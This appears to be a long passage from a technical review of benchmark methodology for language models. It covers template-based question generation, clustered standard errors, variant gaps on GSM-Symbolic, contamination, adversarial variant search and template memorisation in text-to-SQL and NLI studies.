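Treating templates as fixed is sometimes right. If a hospital's search tool accepts only the 174 answerable question types in *EHRSQL*, its score doesn't need to generalise beyond those templates. But the claim that a model "can do grade-school mathematics" also covers templates that nobody has written yet. Whether to treat templates as fixed depends on how the questions were obtained and what the score is for, so a high ρ alone isn't enough to decide. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language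 models, cites work by the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues for this point.

### Are the templates a sample?

The random calculation also assumes that the templates are a random sample of a larger population. Miller calls his population "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". For *GSM-Symbolic* the assumption is reasonable up to a point, because Mirzadeh and colleagues chose their 100 questions at random from the 1,319 in GSM8K's test set. The standard error therefore describes how well the templates represent that test set, but not how well the test set represents grade-school mathematics.

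Most expert-written collections are harder to treat as random samples. *EngTrace* had engineers write templates from textbook problems, and no list exists of the templates they might have written instead. The standard error then estimates how much the score would vary if similar engineers followed the same instructions but chose different problems. It doesn't account for questions that all of them would avoid, such as design questions whose answers a short program can't compute. If models do worse on those questions, adding templates of the usual kind only narrows the interval around a score that is too high. It is safer to read the standard error as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

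Templates can also be related to one another. A model that misunderstands one of the topics in *FinChain* may fail all five templates on it. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.3 between the model's average scores on templates from the same topic, the design effect between templates would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the 290 templates would give about as much information as 132 unrelated ones. When templates are related in this way, the analyst should group the questions by topic instead of by template.

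*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers ready-made benchmarks in general. Its guidance for outside evaluators distinguishes the number of questions from their diversity. The number affects statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, while diversity makes it less likely that a shared quirk drives the result. A generator can add many questions with little effort, but it adds little diversity. Template writers can come closer to truly sampling a domain by listing its topics first, then choosing from the list at random.

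### Calculating the uncertainty

When every template has the same number of instances, an analyst can calculate the standard error without estimating ρ, by dividing the standard deviation of the model's template averages by the square root of the number of templates. In the running example, the averages have a standard deviation of 28.6 points, and dividing by √100 gives 2.9 again. This is the simplest form of the clustered standard error that Miller recommends. His general formula also handles templates with different numbers of instances. He advises researchers to report the number of clusters (groups of related questions) next to the number of questions.

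Another method is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws 100 templates from the 100 with replacement, so that some come up two or three times and others not at all. It then recalculates the score from all the instances of each template drawn. After a few thousand repeats, the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results is the confidence interval. The computer has to draw whole templates, because drawing individual questions would break up the groups and give the misleading 0.6 again.

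A mixed model is more useful when the researcher wants to measure the effect of some change to the questions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used one to re-examine the results of Mirzadeh and colleagues. Its formula is

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

Correct records whether the language model got a question right. Variant is 0 for an original GSM8K question and 1 for a generated version, and Id is the template's number. The term (1|Id) gives every template its own baseline difficulty. The software treats these baselines as following a bell curve and estimates the curve's width together with the effect of Variant.

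The effect applies to the odds of a correct answer. If generated versions halve the odds, a success rate of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, would fall to 67 per cent, or 2 to 1. A success rate of 95 per cent would fall only to about 90 per cent.

This formula lets templates differ in difficulty but assumes that the change in odds is the same for all of them. If new numbers greatly hurt performance on a few templates but don't hurt it on most, the fitted model can understate the uncertainty. Resampling whole templates accounts for this variation because the change in odds can differ between templates. Długosz and colleagues at first fitted the model once per case, but some fits failed, so they switched to refitting it on 2,000 bootstrap samples of the templates. In several cases, the two methods gave different results for whether an effect was statistically significant, even where the single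 fit had produced no warning.

### Item families in educational testing

Exam boards that generate questions have reason to study differences within a template, because pupils' marks are not comparable if one gets an easy instance and another a hard one. Testers normally describe a question by a few numbers, such as its difficulty, how sharply it separates strong pupils from weak ones, and the chance of guessing the answer. In *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning* (2003), Glas and van der Linden proposed a model in which each family of cloned questions has its own distribution of these numbers. In the version described in Glas's *The impact of parameter estimation on computerized adaptive testing with item cloning* (2005), the numbers for each clone come from a normal distribution tied to the parent question.

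If the board knows a family's distribution well, it can give pupils a new instance without trying it out first. Also in 2003, Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson proposed summarising each family by a single curve that shows the chance that a pupil of given ability solves a randomly chosen member. ρ is high when families differ a lot in difficulty and the members of each family are much alike.

In *Item Cloning Variation and the Impact on the Parameters of Response Models*, Lathrop and Cheng (2016) simulated what happens when analysts ignore differences between clones. Estimates of pupils' ability hardly changed, but estimates of the questions' properties were biased. This matters for AI testing because a claim such as "changing the numbers makes the problem harder" is about the questions' properties.

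Exam boards can also estimate a family's distribution from thousands of pupils, whereas an AI evaluator usually has no more than a few dozen models. Evaluators can't reuse the boards' results either, because two instances that are equally hard for pupils may not be equally hard for a model. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns exams where candidates may use an AI assistant, warns that details that make no difference to people can change how well the AI does.

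### Comparing two models

A comparison between models is often more precise than either score. If two models have standard errors of 2.9 points and take different tests, the standard error of the difference is 4.0. If they answer the same questions and their template averages have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.9, because many of the same templates are hard for both models. Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999) made a similar point in *How to deal with `the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, a reply to the way psychologists had applied Clark's argument. They argued that matching the words well can make a separate analysis by word unnecessary.

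Even so, detecting small differences takes many templates. Miller calculates that, under assumptions he considers reasonable, a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a 3-point gap between two models four times out of five. If the differences between the models' scores had a correlation of 0.5 within templates, the test would need at least 485 templates to match 970 independent questions, however many instances each template had.

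Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that even clustered intervals contained the true accuracy less often than they should. Intervals from a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster came closer to the intended rate. A test with 20 templates probably needs such a method, and its interval will be wide.

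Software now makes the standard calculations easy. The Python library *evalci* (2026), for example, computes clustered standard errors and the number of questions needed to detect a given gap. But outsiders often lack the data. Ivanova and her co-authors had to work from each model's overall accuracy because the published results were not broken down by template, and Długosz and colleagues reran 20 models themselves. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (2026) that evaluators should publish the result for every question. For a templated test, a file with the template number and a 1 or 0 for each answer would be enough to calculate everything in this section.

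## What happens to scores when only the names and numbers change?

A model that can solve a word problem should also solve it when only the names and numbers change. Researchers check this by measuring the variant gap, which is the model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on generated variants of them. For example, a model that scores 88 per cent on the originals and 82 per cent on the variants has a variant gap of 6 percentage points.

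The debate about variant gaps centres on *GSM-Symbolic*, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on 100 original questions from GSM8K and 50 variants of each. Every prompt began with the same eight worked examples and included an instruction to think step by step. Most of the models were small open ones, which anyone can download and run. Four came from OpenAI, including o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers.

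### What *GSM-Symbolic* found

The table gives the accuracy of ten of the models, in per cent. The first two columns of scores show the variant gap. The next two are for harder versions of the templates, with one or two extra clauses, like the price changes added to the phone call question. The last is for GSM-NoOp (short for "no operation"), whose templates include an extra sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

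| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80 | 74.0 | 57.4 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
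| GPT-4o-mini | 95 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most of the open models lost between 4 and 12 points when the names and numbers changed. GPT-4o lost almost nothing, and o1-mini did slightly better on the variants.

Some of the published figures look like copying errors. Seven of the models appear in two versions, a raw one and one that the developer trained further to follow instructions. In five of these pairs, both versions have exactly the same average score on the variants, with the same spread, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. For the raw Gemma-7b, the paper gives 50 per cent on the originals and 25.6 on the variants, the largest gap of any model. But when Długosz and colleagues reran the test, the raw model scored 48 and 47.7, and the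 instruction-following version scored 31 and 22.8. The paper's variant score for the raw model probably belongs to the other version, so the table above leaves out the raw versions in those five pairs.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed only the names or only the numbers, to separate their effects. Average scores stayed close to the score on the original questions when only the names changed. They fell more when only the numbers changed, and further when both did. Scores also varied more from one set of 100 questions to the next when the numbers changed.

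GSM-Symbolic takes the variation in scores between its question sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9b's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. But scores would have varied even more if the answers had been independent, as the previous section showed. Gemma2-9b also sometimes solved an original question but failed the same question with a different name in it. This is better evidence of fragility, because one would not expect it of a pupil who understood the problem.

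Adding clauses had a much larger effect than changing names and numbers. Gemma2-27b-it lost 9 per cent of its correct answers with the first added clause and another 21 per cent with the second. If the model had a fixed chance of a slip at each step, the two losses would be about equal. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the accelerating loss fits a model that looks for similar solutions in its training data, because long problems have fewer close matches. However, their clauses do not each add exactly one step, and the second may be harder than the first. Another model they tested, o1-preview, did as well with two extra clauses as with none.

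The irrelevant sentences lowered scores the most. Phi-3-mini scored more than 65 points below its result on the full GSM8K test, and even o1-preview scored almost 19 points below its result on the 100 original questions. In one question, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and some paper for $19. The question asks what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The listed prices are this year's, so he owes $291, but o1-preview took off 10 per cent and answered $261.90.

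The stronger models did no better when the prompt included eight solved variants of the same question without the irrelevant sentence, although a few weaker models improved a lot. Eight solved examples from other GSM-NoOp questions did not help either.

Some of these questions are less clear than Liam's. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyers mean to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The official answer ignores the donation. The models subtracted the donated items first, and a person might do the same, since people usually assume that a condition is there for a reason. Without scores from people on the same questions, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from careless reading and how much from odd questions.

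Based on these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that language models imitate the steps of solutions in their training data rather than carry out genuine logical reasoning.

### Does the gap survive a second test?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the gaps were statistically significant by comparing the 50 scores on the variants with the single score on the originals, which they treated as exact. But a score on 100 questions has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, about the size of many of the gaps. In a later version of the paper, they accept that most of their results are not significant under the assumptions of critics who account for this error. They defend their own assumptions with their earlier argument about a true reasoner.

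Długosz and colleagues (2026) reran 20 of the open models and analysed the answers with the mixed model described in the previous section. Tested individually, 8 of the 20 had a statistically significant gap. About one in 20 tests would be expected to look significant by chance, and after they corrected for this, only Phi-2's gap was still significant. The model's accuracy fell from 60 to 39.7 per cent.

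These results don't rule out a small gap in most of the models. With only 100 original questions, a gap of 5 points is hard to distinguish from chance in any single model. But accuracy was lower on the variants in 19 of the 20 models, and the average gap was 5.3 points. The results are not independent, because all the models answered the same questions, but such a consistent direction still needs an explanation.

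One explanation is that the generated questions contain larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in the two sets of questions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the shares of each set that fall below the same threshold. It was 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The numbers differ because the templates' constraints rule out most combinations of values, so the researchers had to widen the ranges to get enough valid questions.

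Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed the wider ranges but thought they didn't matter, because the models rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size. They checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9 per cent were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 per cent on the variants. But if a solution takes four calculations and one mistake spoils the answer, these rates mean that all the arithmetic is correct in 95.7 per cent of solutions on GSM8K and 93.4 per cent on the variants. That 2.3-point difference is a large part of the 3.4-point gap that Długosz and colleagues measured for the same model.

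They then added a measure of the size of the numbers to the mixed model:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The sum runs over every whole number n written as digits in the question. For the cooking question, γ is 5.0 with the numbers 6, 30, 10 and 60, and 6.3 with 10, 50, 18 and 200. Once the analysis took γ into account, the gap was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

Large numbers do not necessarily explain the whole gap in those four models. On the mixed model's log-odds scale, allowing for γ reduced the estimated effect by about half for Phi-3.5-mini and by 40 per cent for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, but only by about a fifth for gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it. The gaps in the two Gemma models had been barely significant, so a small reduction was enough to make them no longer significant.

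The format of the examples in the prompt also mattered. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the eight worked solutions in four other formats, two in plain language and two as Python programs. Five of the eight models showed no significant gap in any of the new formats. Changing the format often affected scores much more than changing the names and numbers. Meta's raw Llama-3-8B scored 55 per cent on the originals with the usual prompt, but only 21 per cent after a simple rewording of the examples, often because it gave no answer.

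The study tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, a rough measure of a model's size), and none of the 20 is recent. Its measure γ ignores fractions and decimals. The re-analysis also covers only changes to names and numbers, so it doesn't change the finding that extra clauses and irrelevant sentences cause large score drops.

### Four possible causes

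A variant gap can have several causes, and each would show up in a different way.

| Cause | How it would produce a gap | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model saw the original questions in training | The model also does worse on new questions of equal difficulty, and gives the text of the originals an unusually high probability |
| Harder arithmetic | The variants contain larger numbers | The gap disappears if a program does the calculations, or if the new numbers have as many digits as the old ones |
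| Format sensitivity | The model does well on the originals only with a familiar prompt | The gap comes and goes when the prompt changes but the questions do not |
| Weak reasoning | The model picks the wrong steps | The steps are still wrong after someone corrects the arithmetic, with numbers of the same size and in every format |

Weak reasoning alone can't produce a gap between scores on the original questions and the variants. A model that cannot work out the right steps should fail both equally often, unless something makes the originals easier, such as the model having seen them before. The argument of Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore depends partly on contamination, which they suggest as a possible explanation.

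Phi-2 is an example of how the tests in the last column work. With prompts in plain language, it did much worse on the variants than on the originals. When it wrote a short Python program instead and the computer did the arithmetic, it scored 63 per cent on the originals and 66.6 per cent on the variants. It could evidently find the right steps for the new questions, so weak reasoning does not explain the gap. Either the new calculations were too hard for it, or it had memorized the results of the old ones.

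*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Kim and Ross, 2025) separates arithmetic from reasoning more directly, using a set of generated questions called GSM-Ranges. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and made variants at six levels of number size. At the first level, every new number has as many digits as the one it replaces. At the sixth, the numbers run from one million to ten million, so a dance teacher in a question may give 3,124,213 classes a day.

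To classify each wrong answer, GPT-4o translated the model's reasoning into a program, which a computer ran. If the program gave the right answer, the model had only miscalculated or miscopied a number. Otherwise, the model's method was wrong. The researchers checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197. The table gives the percentage of answers with each kind of error.

| Model | Wrong method: originals | Same number of digits | Millions | Wrong arithmetic: originals | Same number of digits | Millions |
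|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 2 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the new numbers had as many digits as the originals, total errors rose by an average of only about 1.5 points across the nine models that took the full test, compared with the 5.3-point gap in the re-run of *GSM-Symbolic*. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and Shrestha and colleagues left out questions that need division. Still, it suggests that larger numbers account for much of the usual gap.

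Larger numbers also led some models to choose the wrong method more often, even though the correct method stayed the same. Gemma 2 2B chose a wrong method on 24.3 per cent of questions at the first level and 38.5 per cent at the sixth. So harder arithmetic and weak reasoning are not entirely separate causes of wrong answers, at least in small models. However, when four of the models were given 48 attempts at each question, they used a correct method at least once on 94 or 95 of 100 questions, even with numbers in the millions. Those models could therefore find a correct method for most of these questions, but not reliably.

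Newly written problems are better for detecting contamination. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from a language model. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

They also checked that the new questions were about as hard as the old ones. People asked to pick the one new question out of five were right 21.8 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 20 per cent. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.36 new questions and 4.07 old ones. Two models from before GSM8K's publication scored about the same on both sets.

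Some later models did up to 8 points worse on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse for almost every model and size, but the leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. Models that assigned the text of GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if it had been in their training data. But the correlation was weak (0.36). The Llemma models showed almost no drop even though their training data included a few GSM8K questions, and one Mistral-based model had a large drop even though it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, for instance by collecting training data similar to it or keeping whichever version scores best on it.

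Zhang and colleagues also found that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop. It seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. The researchers lean towards thinking that a strong enough model learns to solve this kind of problem even if it has seen some of the test.

Phi-2 lost 6 points on GSM1k's new human-written questions but 20 on *GSM-Symbolic*'s template variants in the re-run (12 in the original study). If contamination were the whole explanation, the losses would probably be similar. The two tests use different prompts and samples of questions, and only GSM1k controls the size of the numbers. An effect of number size would fit the finding that Phi-2's gap disappears when a computer does the arithmetic.

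Researchers have also made variants of harder mathematics problems. Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues rewrote questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, as programs that produce a new version for every test. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the results suggest substantial contamination, even in the leading models of early 2024. Aryan Gulati and colleagues built a benchmark with variants of problems from the Putnam, a competition for university students.

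Score gaps on competition problems are harder to interpret than gaps on word problems about shopping. The solution to a competition problem may depend on a special property of a number, such as being prime or one less than a power of two. Changing the number can then make the problem much harder or require a different method, so a model might do worse on the variants even if it had never seen the originals.

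### Searching for the hardest variant

All these studies choose variants at random, so they measure a model's average performance. A model could do well on average and still fail on particular combinations of names and numbers. Mondorf and colleagues look for those combinations with a method called logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS). "Logic-preserving" means that every variant comes from the same template and has the same solution steps.

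The method needs a score for how difficult a variant is for a given model. The researchers first collect 200 of the model's correct responses to other variants of the template. While a model writes a response, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that represent the text so far. LPDS takes the average of these lists at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. It then measures how far a new response lies from the correct ones:

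MD = (H − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H − μ)

H is the average for the new response, μ is the mean for the 200 correct responses, and Σ describes how the correct responses vary around that mean. MD is known as the Mahalanobis distance. If H were a single number, MD would be the square of its distance from the mean in standard deviations. A high MD indicates that the response is unlike the model's usual correct solutions.

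The score predicts errors fairly well. In pairs of one wrong and one correct response by Llama-3.1-8B to *GSM-Symbolic* questions, the wrong response had the higher score 80 per cent of the time. The success rate was 78 per cent for a simpler measure, which counts the words or word fragments that would have to change to make the response correct. The model's own confidence predicted errors little better than chance.

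The search starts from one variant and proceeds in rounds:

1. The program changes one slot at a time to create many new variants, and adds a few random ones.
2. A cheap score based only on the question's text narrows them down.
3. The model answers the remaining variants, and the program calculates MD for each response.
4. The 16 variants with the highest scores go into the next round.

After six rounds, on the median template, Llama-3.1-8B failed every variant the search had kept. Over all 15 rounds, the program tries up to 3,840 variants per template. The cooking template has only 2,096 different calculations, so for a template that small it would be simpler to try them all, at least with one name and one food.

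To measure how much the search adds, Mondorf and colleagues compared accuracy on all the variants it tried with accuracy on the same number of random ones. Relative to the original questions, Llama-3.2-3B lost 17.6 points on the search's variants and 9.7 points on the random ones. Qwen-2.5-72B, a much larger model, lost 9.0 and 2.2 points. In the most extreme case among the models and sets of templates, the loss with the search was five times the loss with random sampling. Llama-3.1-70B was the most robust model, losing only 2.3 points, but its accuracy was just 42 per cent on the hardest twentieth of the variants the search tried.

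A search like this is a stress test and does not estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. It selects variants because the model's responses to them look unusual, so the selection itself causes part of the drop in accuracy. For a company that uses a model to calculate drug doses, though, the existence of such failures may matter more than the model's average accuracy.

The hard variants were also useful for training. Mondorf and colleagues took variants that Llama-3.1-8B had answered wrongly, divided them into three equal groups by difficulty score, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group. They then tested each copy on templates it had not trained on. The table shows each copy's accuracy on all the test questions and on the hardest third of the test questions that the original model got wrong.

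| Training questions | All test questions | Hardest third of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 0 |
| Easiest third | 72.9 | 36.8 |
| Middle third | 81.1 | 53.4 |
| Hardest third | 83.0 | 85.7 |

Training on hard variants gave the best results overall, although training on easy ones did slightly better on the easiest failures (78.2 per cent compared with 73.7). The test set held only about 15 templates from *GSM-Symbolic*, so each score is uncertain by several points, according to the calculations in the previous section. The difference between the last two rows of the middle column could easily be chance, but the jump from 36.8 to 85.7 per cent is much too large to be.

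### Has the gap closed?

For leading models and grade-school problems, the variant gap has closed. GPT-4o had almost no gap in 2024. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, made between 4 and 8 errors per 100 questions on the originals and at every level of *GSM-Ranges*, including the one with numbers in the millions. However, its responses were longer when the numbers changed, averaging 253 tokens (words or parts of words) on the original questions, 288 with new numbers of the same length, and 580 with numbers in the millions. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen the originals before and needed less reasoning for them. If so, contamination shortened its responses without raising its score.

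The five studies of grade-school mathematics in this section include no frontier model newer than o3-mini, so their percentages describe an earlier generation of models. Changing the numbers did not lower o3-mini's score, so there is little reason to expect the drop to have returned in stronger models.

*A2RBench* (2026), a newer test of abstract puzzles, supports the same conclusion. It compares 108 starting puzzles with generated variants of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 25.0 per cent of the starting puzzles and 28.0 per cent of the variants. The puzzles are hard enough for the model that changing them could have lowered its score, but the score did not fall.

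Irrelevant information has been a more persistent problem. The best score on GSM-NoOp in 2024 was 77.4 per cent, by o1-preview. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested the same weakness by adding an irrelevant passage to questions from a graduate economics exam. Models that reason by default scored higher overall, but the passage lowered their accuracy about as much as it did for models with no reasoning mode. The estimated drop was 2.6 points smaller for the reasoning models, with a standard error of 3.0, so a modest benefit from reasoning is still possible.

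## Can a model memorise a template without having seen the question?

A model can learn the fixed parts of a template from some instances and use what it learned to answer others. Neither a test on fresh instances nor the variant gap is likely to reveal this.

People who build generators sometimes argue the opposite. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, present a library of more than 100 generators with verifiers, and write that generating questions "eliminates memorization concerns by ensuring that no two generated instances are identical". Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

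1. The generator draws new values for each question, so no two instances are the same.
2. The model therefore didn't see the test instances in training.
3. A model can't remember what it hasn't seen, so its correct answers must come from skill.

The first step depends on the size of the template. The cooking template has only 2,096 different calculations, so most of its "new" questions would soon differ from old ones only in the cook's name or the food. *Reasoning Gym* includes a task in which the model spells a word backwards, and in one experiment training began with three-letter words. There are only 17,576 three-letter strings, and far fewer are words. Generators with much larger ranges, such as those of Saxton and colleagues, satisfy the first two steps.

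The third step fails even for those, because a model doesn't have to remember a whole question. Every instance of the cooking template has the same sentences apart from the slots, the same formula, and a whole number of minutes as its answer. A short program could look for the words "can peel", take the four numbers in order (a, b, c and d) and calculate d / a + (d / b) × c. It would answer every instance correctly, including those with new names. But it couldn't answer the question about a joiner who sands and varnishes boards, although that question has the same formula.

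This is template memorisation, in which a model learns a template's fixed wording or solution path and so answers new instances without the general skill. A language model probably doesn't contain anything as neat as that program, but training reinforces any method that gives the right answers, and this one works on every training question from the template.

The best reply is that with enough variation, learning the template amounts to learning the skill. Stojanovski and colleagues' generators vary not just names and numbers but also structure, such as the depth of a proof or the kinds of constraint in a puzzle, and style, such as the way a problem is framed. A simpler example is a generator of addition sums with numbers of any length. Even if its wording never changes, a model must be able to add to answer every sum, so memorising this template would mean learning to add.

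The reply is right about some generators and wrong about others. The number of different solution paths is a better guide to which than the number of possible instances. The cooking template has one path, however many names the author lists. The storm-water template in *EngTrace* has two, one for land with a single use and one for land with two uses. A generator of logic puzzles may have more paths than any model could store.

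Structural variation also covers only what the template's author thought to vary. Stojanovski and colleagues found that the scores of leading models of early 2025 fell sharply when they moved from easy to hard settings, and suggest that models may be recognising and applying solution templates. But a model that reasoned through each question would also do worse on harder ones, so the drop doesn't show whether models are relying on templates.

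### Database questions

The clearest early demonstration comes from systems that translate English questions into SQL database queries. Here, the answers follow templates. "What states border Texas?" and "What states border Massachusetts?" need the same query with a different state in one slot, and people may phrase each question in many ways.

Researchers usually split text-to-SQL data into training and test sets at random, question by question. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* that most queries in the resulting test sets had already appeared in training with different names in them. They proposed splitting by query instead, so that all questions whose queries differ only in the names go into the same set.

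One system, built to show what the random split measures, cannot compose a query. It collects all the query templates in the training data. For each new question, a small neural network predicts which stored template to use and which words of the question belong in its slots.

The table shows the percentage of correct queries for this system and for a more flexible network, which writes a query piece by piece and can copy names from the question.

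| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Stored templates, random split | Stored templates, query split | Flexible network, random split | Flexible network, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 80 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 4 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46 | 0 | 51 | 32 |
| Scholar (publications) | 4.2 | 52 | 0 | 59 | 5 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57 | 0 | 71 | 20 |
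| IMDB (films) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 9 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

The stored-template system scores 0 on the query split because the correct template is never in its store, but it beat every other system in the study on the random split of Advising. If it had always picked the right template and filled the slots correctly, it would have scored between 69 and 100 per cent on the random splits of the first five datasets.

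The flexible network's design allowed it to write new queries, but it had learned to do much the same as the stored-template system. Its score on Advising fell from 70 per cent to 0. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues examined its output on the query split and found that, for 675 of the 705 test questions, it had written a wrong query that matched another query in the dataset apart from the names.

In the last three datasets few queries occur more than once, so even a random split holds out most of them. The network probably does well on Academic because of how the dataset's questions are built. They all begin with "return me" and then add conditions, such as an author, or an author and a journal. A new query is often a new combination of familiar parts, so a held-out template can be quite easy.

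A random split can still be the right choice if the training data cover everything users will ask, because the developer then mainly needs to know whether the system handles new phrasings and names. Lee and colleagues put every question template in the training, validation and test sets of the hospital benchmark *EHRSQL*. T5, a language model from Google, answered about 95 per cent of the answerable test questions correctly, but that result covers only the benchmark's own question types.

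Newer models are better at composing queries. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025) used a corrected version of the Spider benchmark and kept the test templates out of training. Fine-tuned versions of T5 and Llama 3 scored between 67 and 74 per cent, and GPT-4, which saw only some worked examples in its prompt, scored 86. The paper gives no results for a random split of the same data, so these figures don't show how much holding out the templates lowered the scores. When the test queries were instead longer than any in training, the fine-tuned models scored 24 to 36 per cent and GPT-4 scored 66.

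### Fine-tuning on challenge sets

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups fine-tuned models on challenge sets, which are test questions designed to expose a known weakness. Many of these sets come from templates. The models were tiny by today's standards, but the researchers knew exactly which challenge questions each one had trained on, which outsiders seldom know about a commercial model.

Most of this work used a task called natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues published HANS, a challenge set designed to catch models that take shortcuts, such as assuming that the second sentence follows if it reuses words from the first. That shortcut fails when the first sentence is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the second is "The doctor paid the actor".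 McCoy and colleagues also added sentences from the HANS templates to the training data. *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) reports that this helped to prevent the shortcuts, but that the improvement on held-out cases was inconsistent.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out why a model fails a challenge set. They fine-tune the model on a small number of the set's questions and test it on the rest. If its score recovers, its original training data probably lacked such examples. If its score doesn't change, the weakness is in the model. A third possible result is that its score on ordinary questions falls.

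One set consisted of ordinary sentence pairs with "and true is true" added to the second sentence. Training on 100 of these closed more than 90 per cent of the gap for one model. Misspelled words still caused problems after fine-tuning.

On a set testing numerical reasoning, the same model closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, but its score on ordinary questions dropped substantially. A hundred examples are hardly enough to teach a model arithmetic, so Liu and colleagues looked at how the set was made. In 35 per cent of the pairs, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and the answer to 95 per cent of these was "neutral". A model that learned to answer "neutral" whenever it saw either phrase would get a third of the whole set right, and three simple rules were enough to score above 80 per cent.

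In one pair in the set, Tim has 350 pounds of cement in the first sentence and less than 750 pounds in the second. The second sentence follows from the first, but a model using the rule would answer "neutral".

In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) objected that a recovered score doesn't show whether the model learned the skill or just the challenge set. They wrote 30 templates for sentences containing numbers. For example, "My marriage, despite much frustration, lasted more than 7 years" implies that the marriage lasted more than 2 years. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from Google, and tested it on templates it hadn't trained on. It did well after about 10,000 training examples and was nearly perfect after 100,000. Liu and colleagues' reasoning would imply that BERT had learned to compare numbers.

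In a second experiment, Rozen and colleagues used the same templates for training and testing but changed the range of the numbers. They trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299. Its accuracy stayed below 70 per cent even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped improving.

They suggest that BERT had mostly memorised particular pairs of numbers. This is plausible because the 20 numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs. With 20,000 examples, BERT would see each pair about 50 times, so it could learn that 34 is less than 41 as a separate fact. Holding out templates would not have exposed this, because BERT had memorised the contents of the slots.

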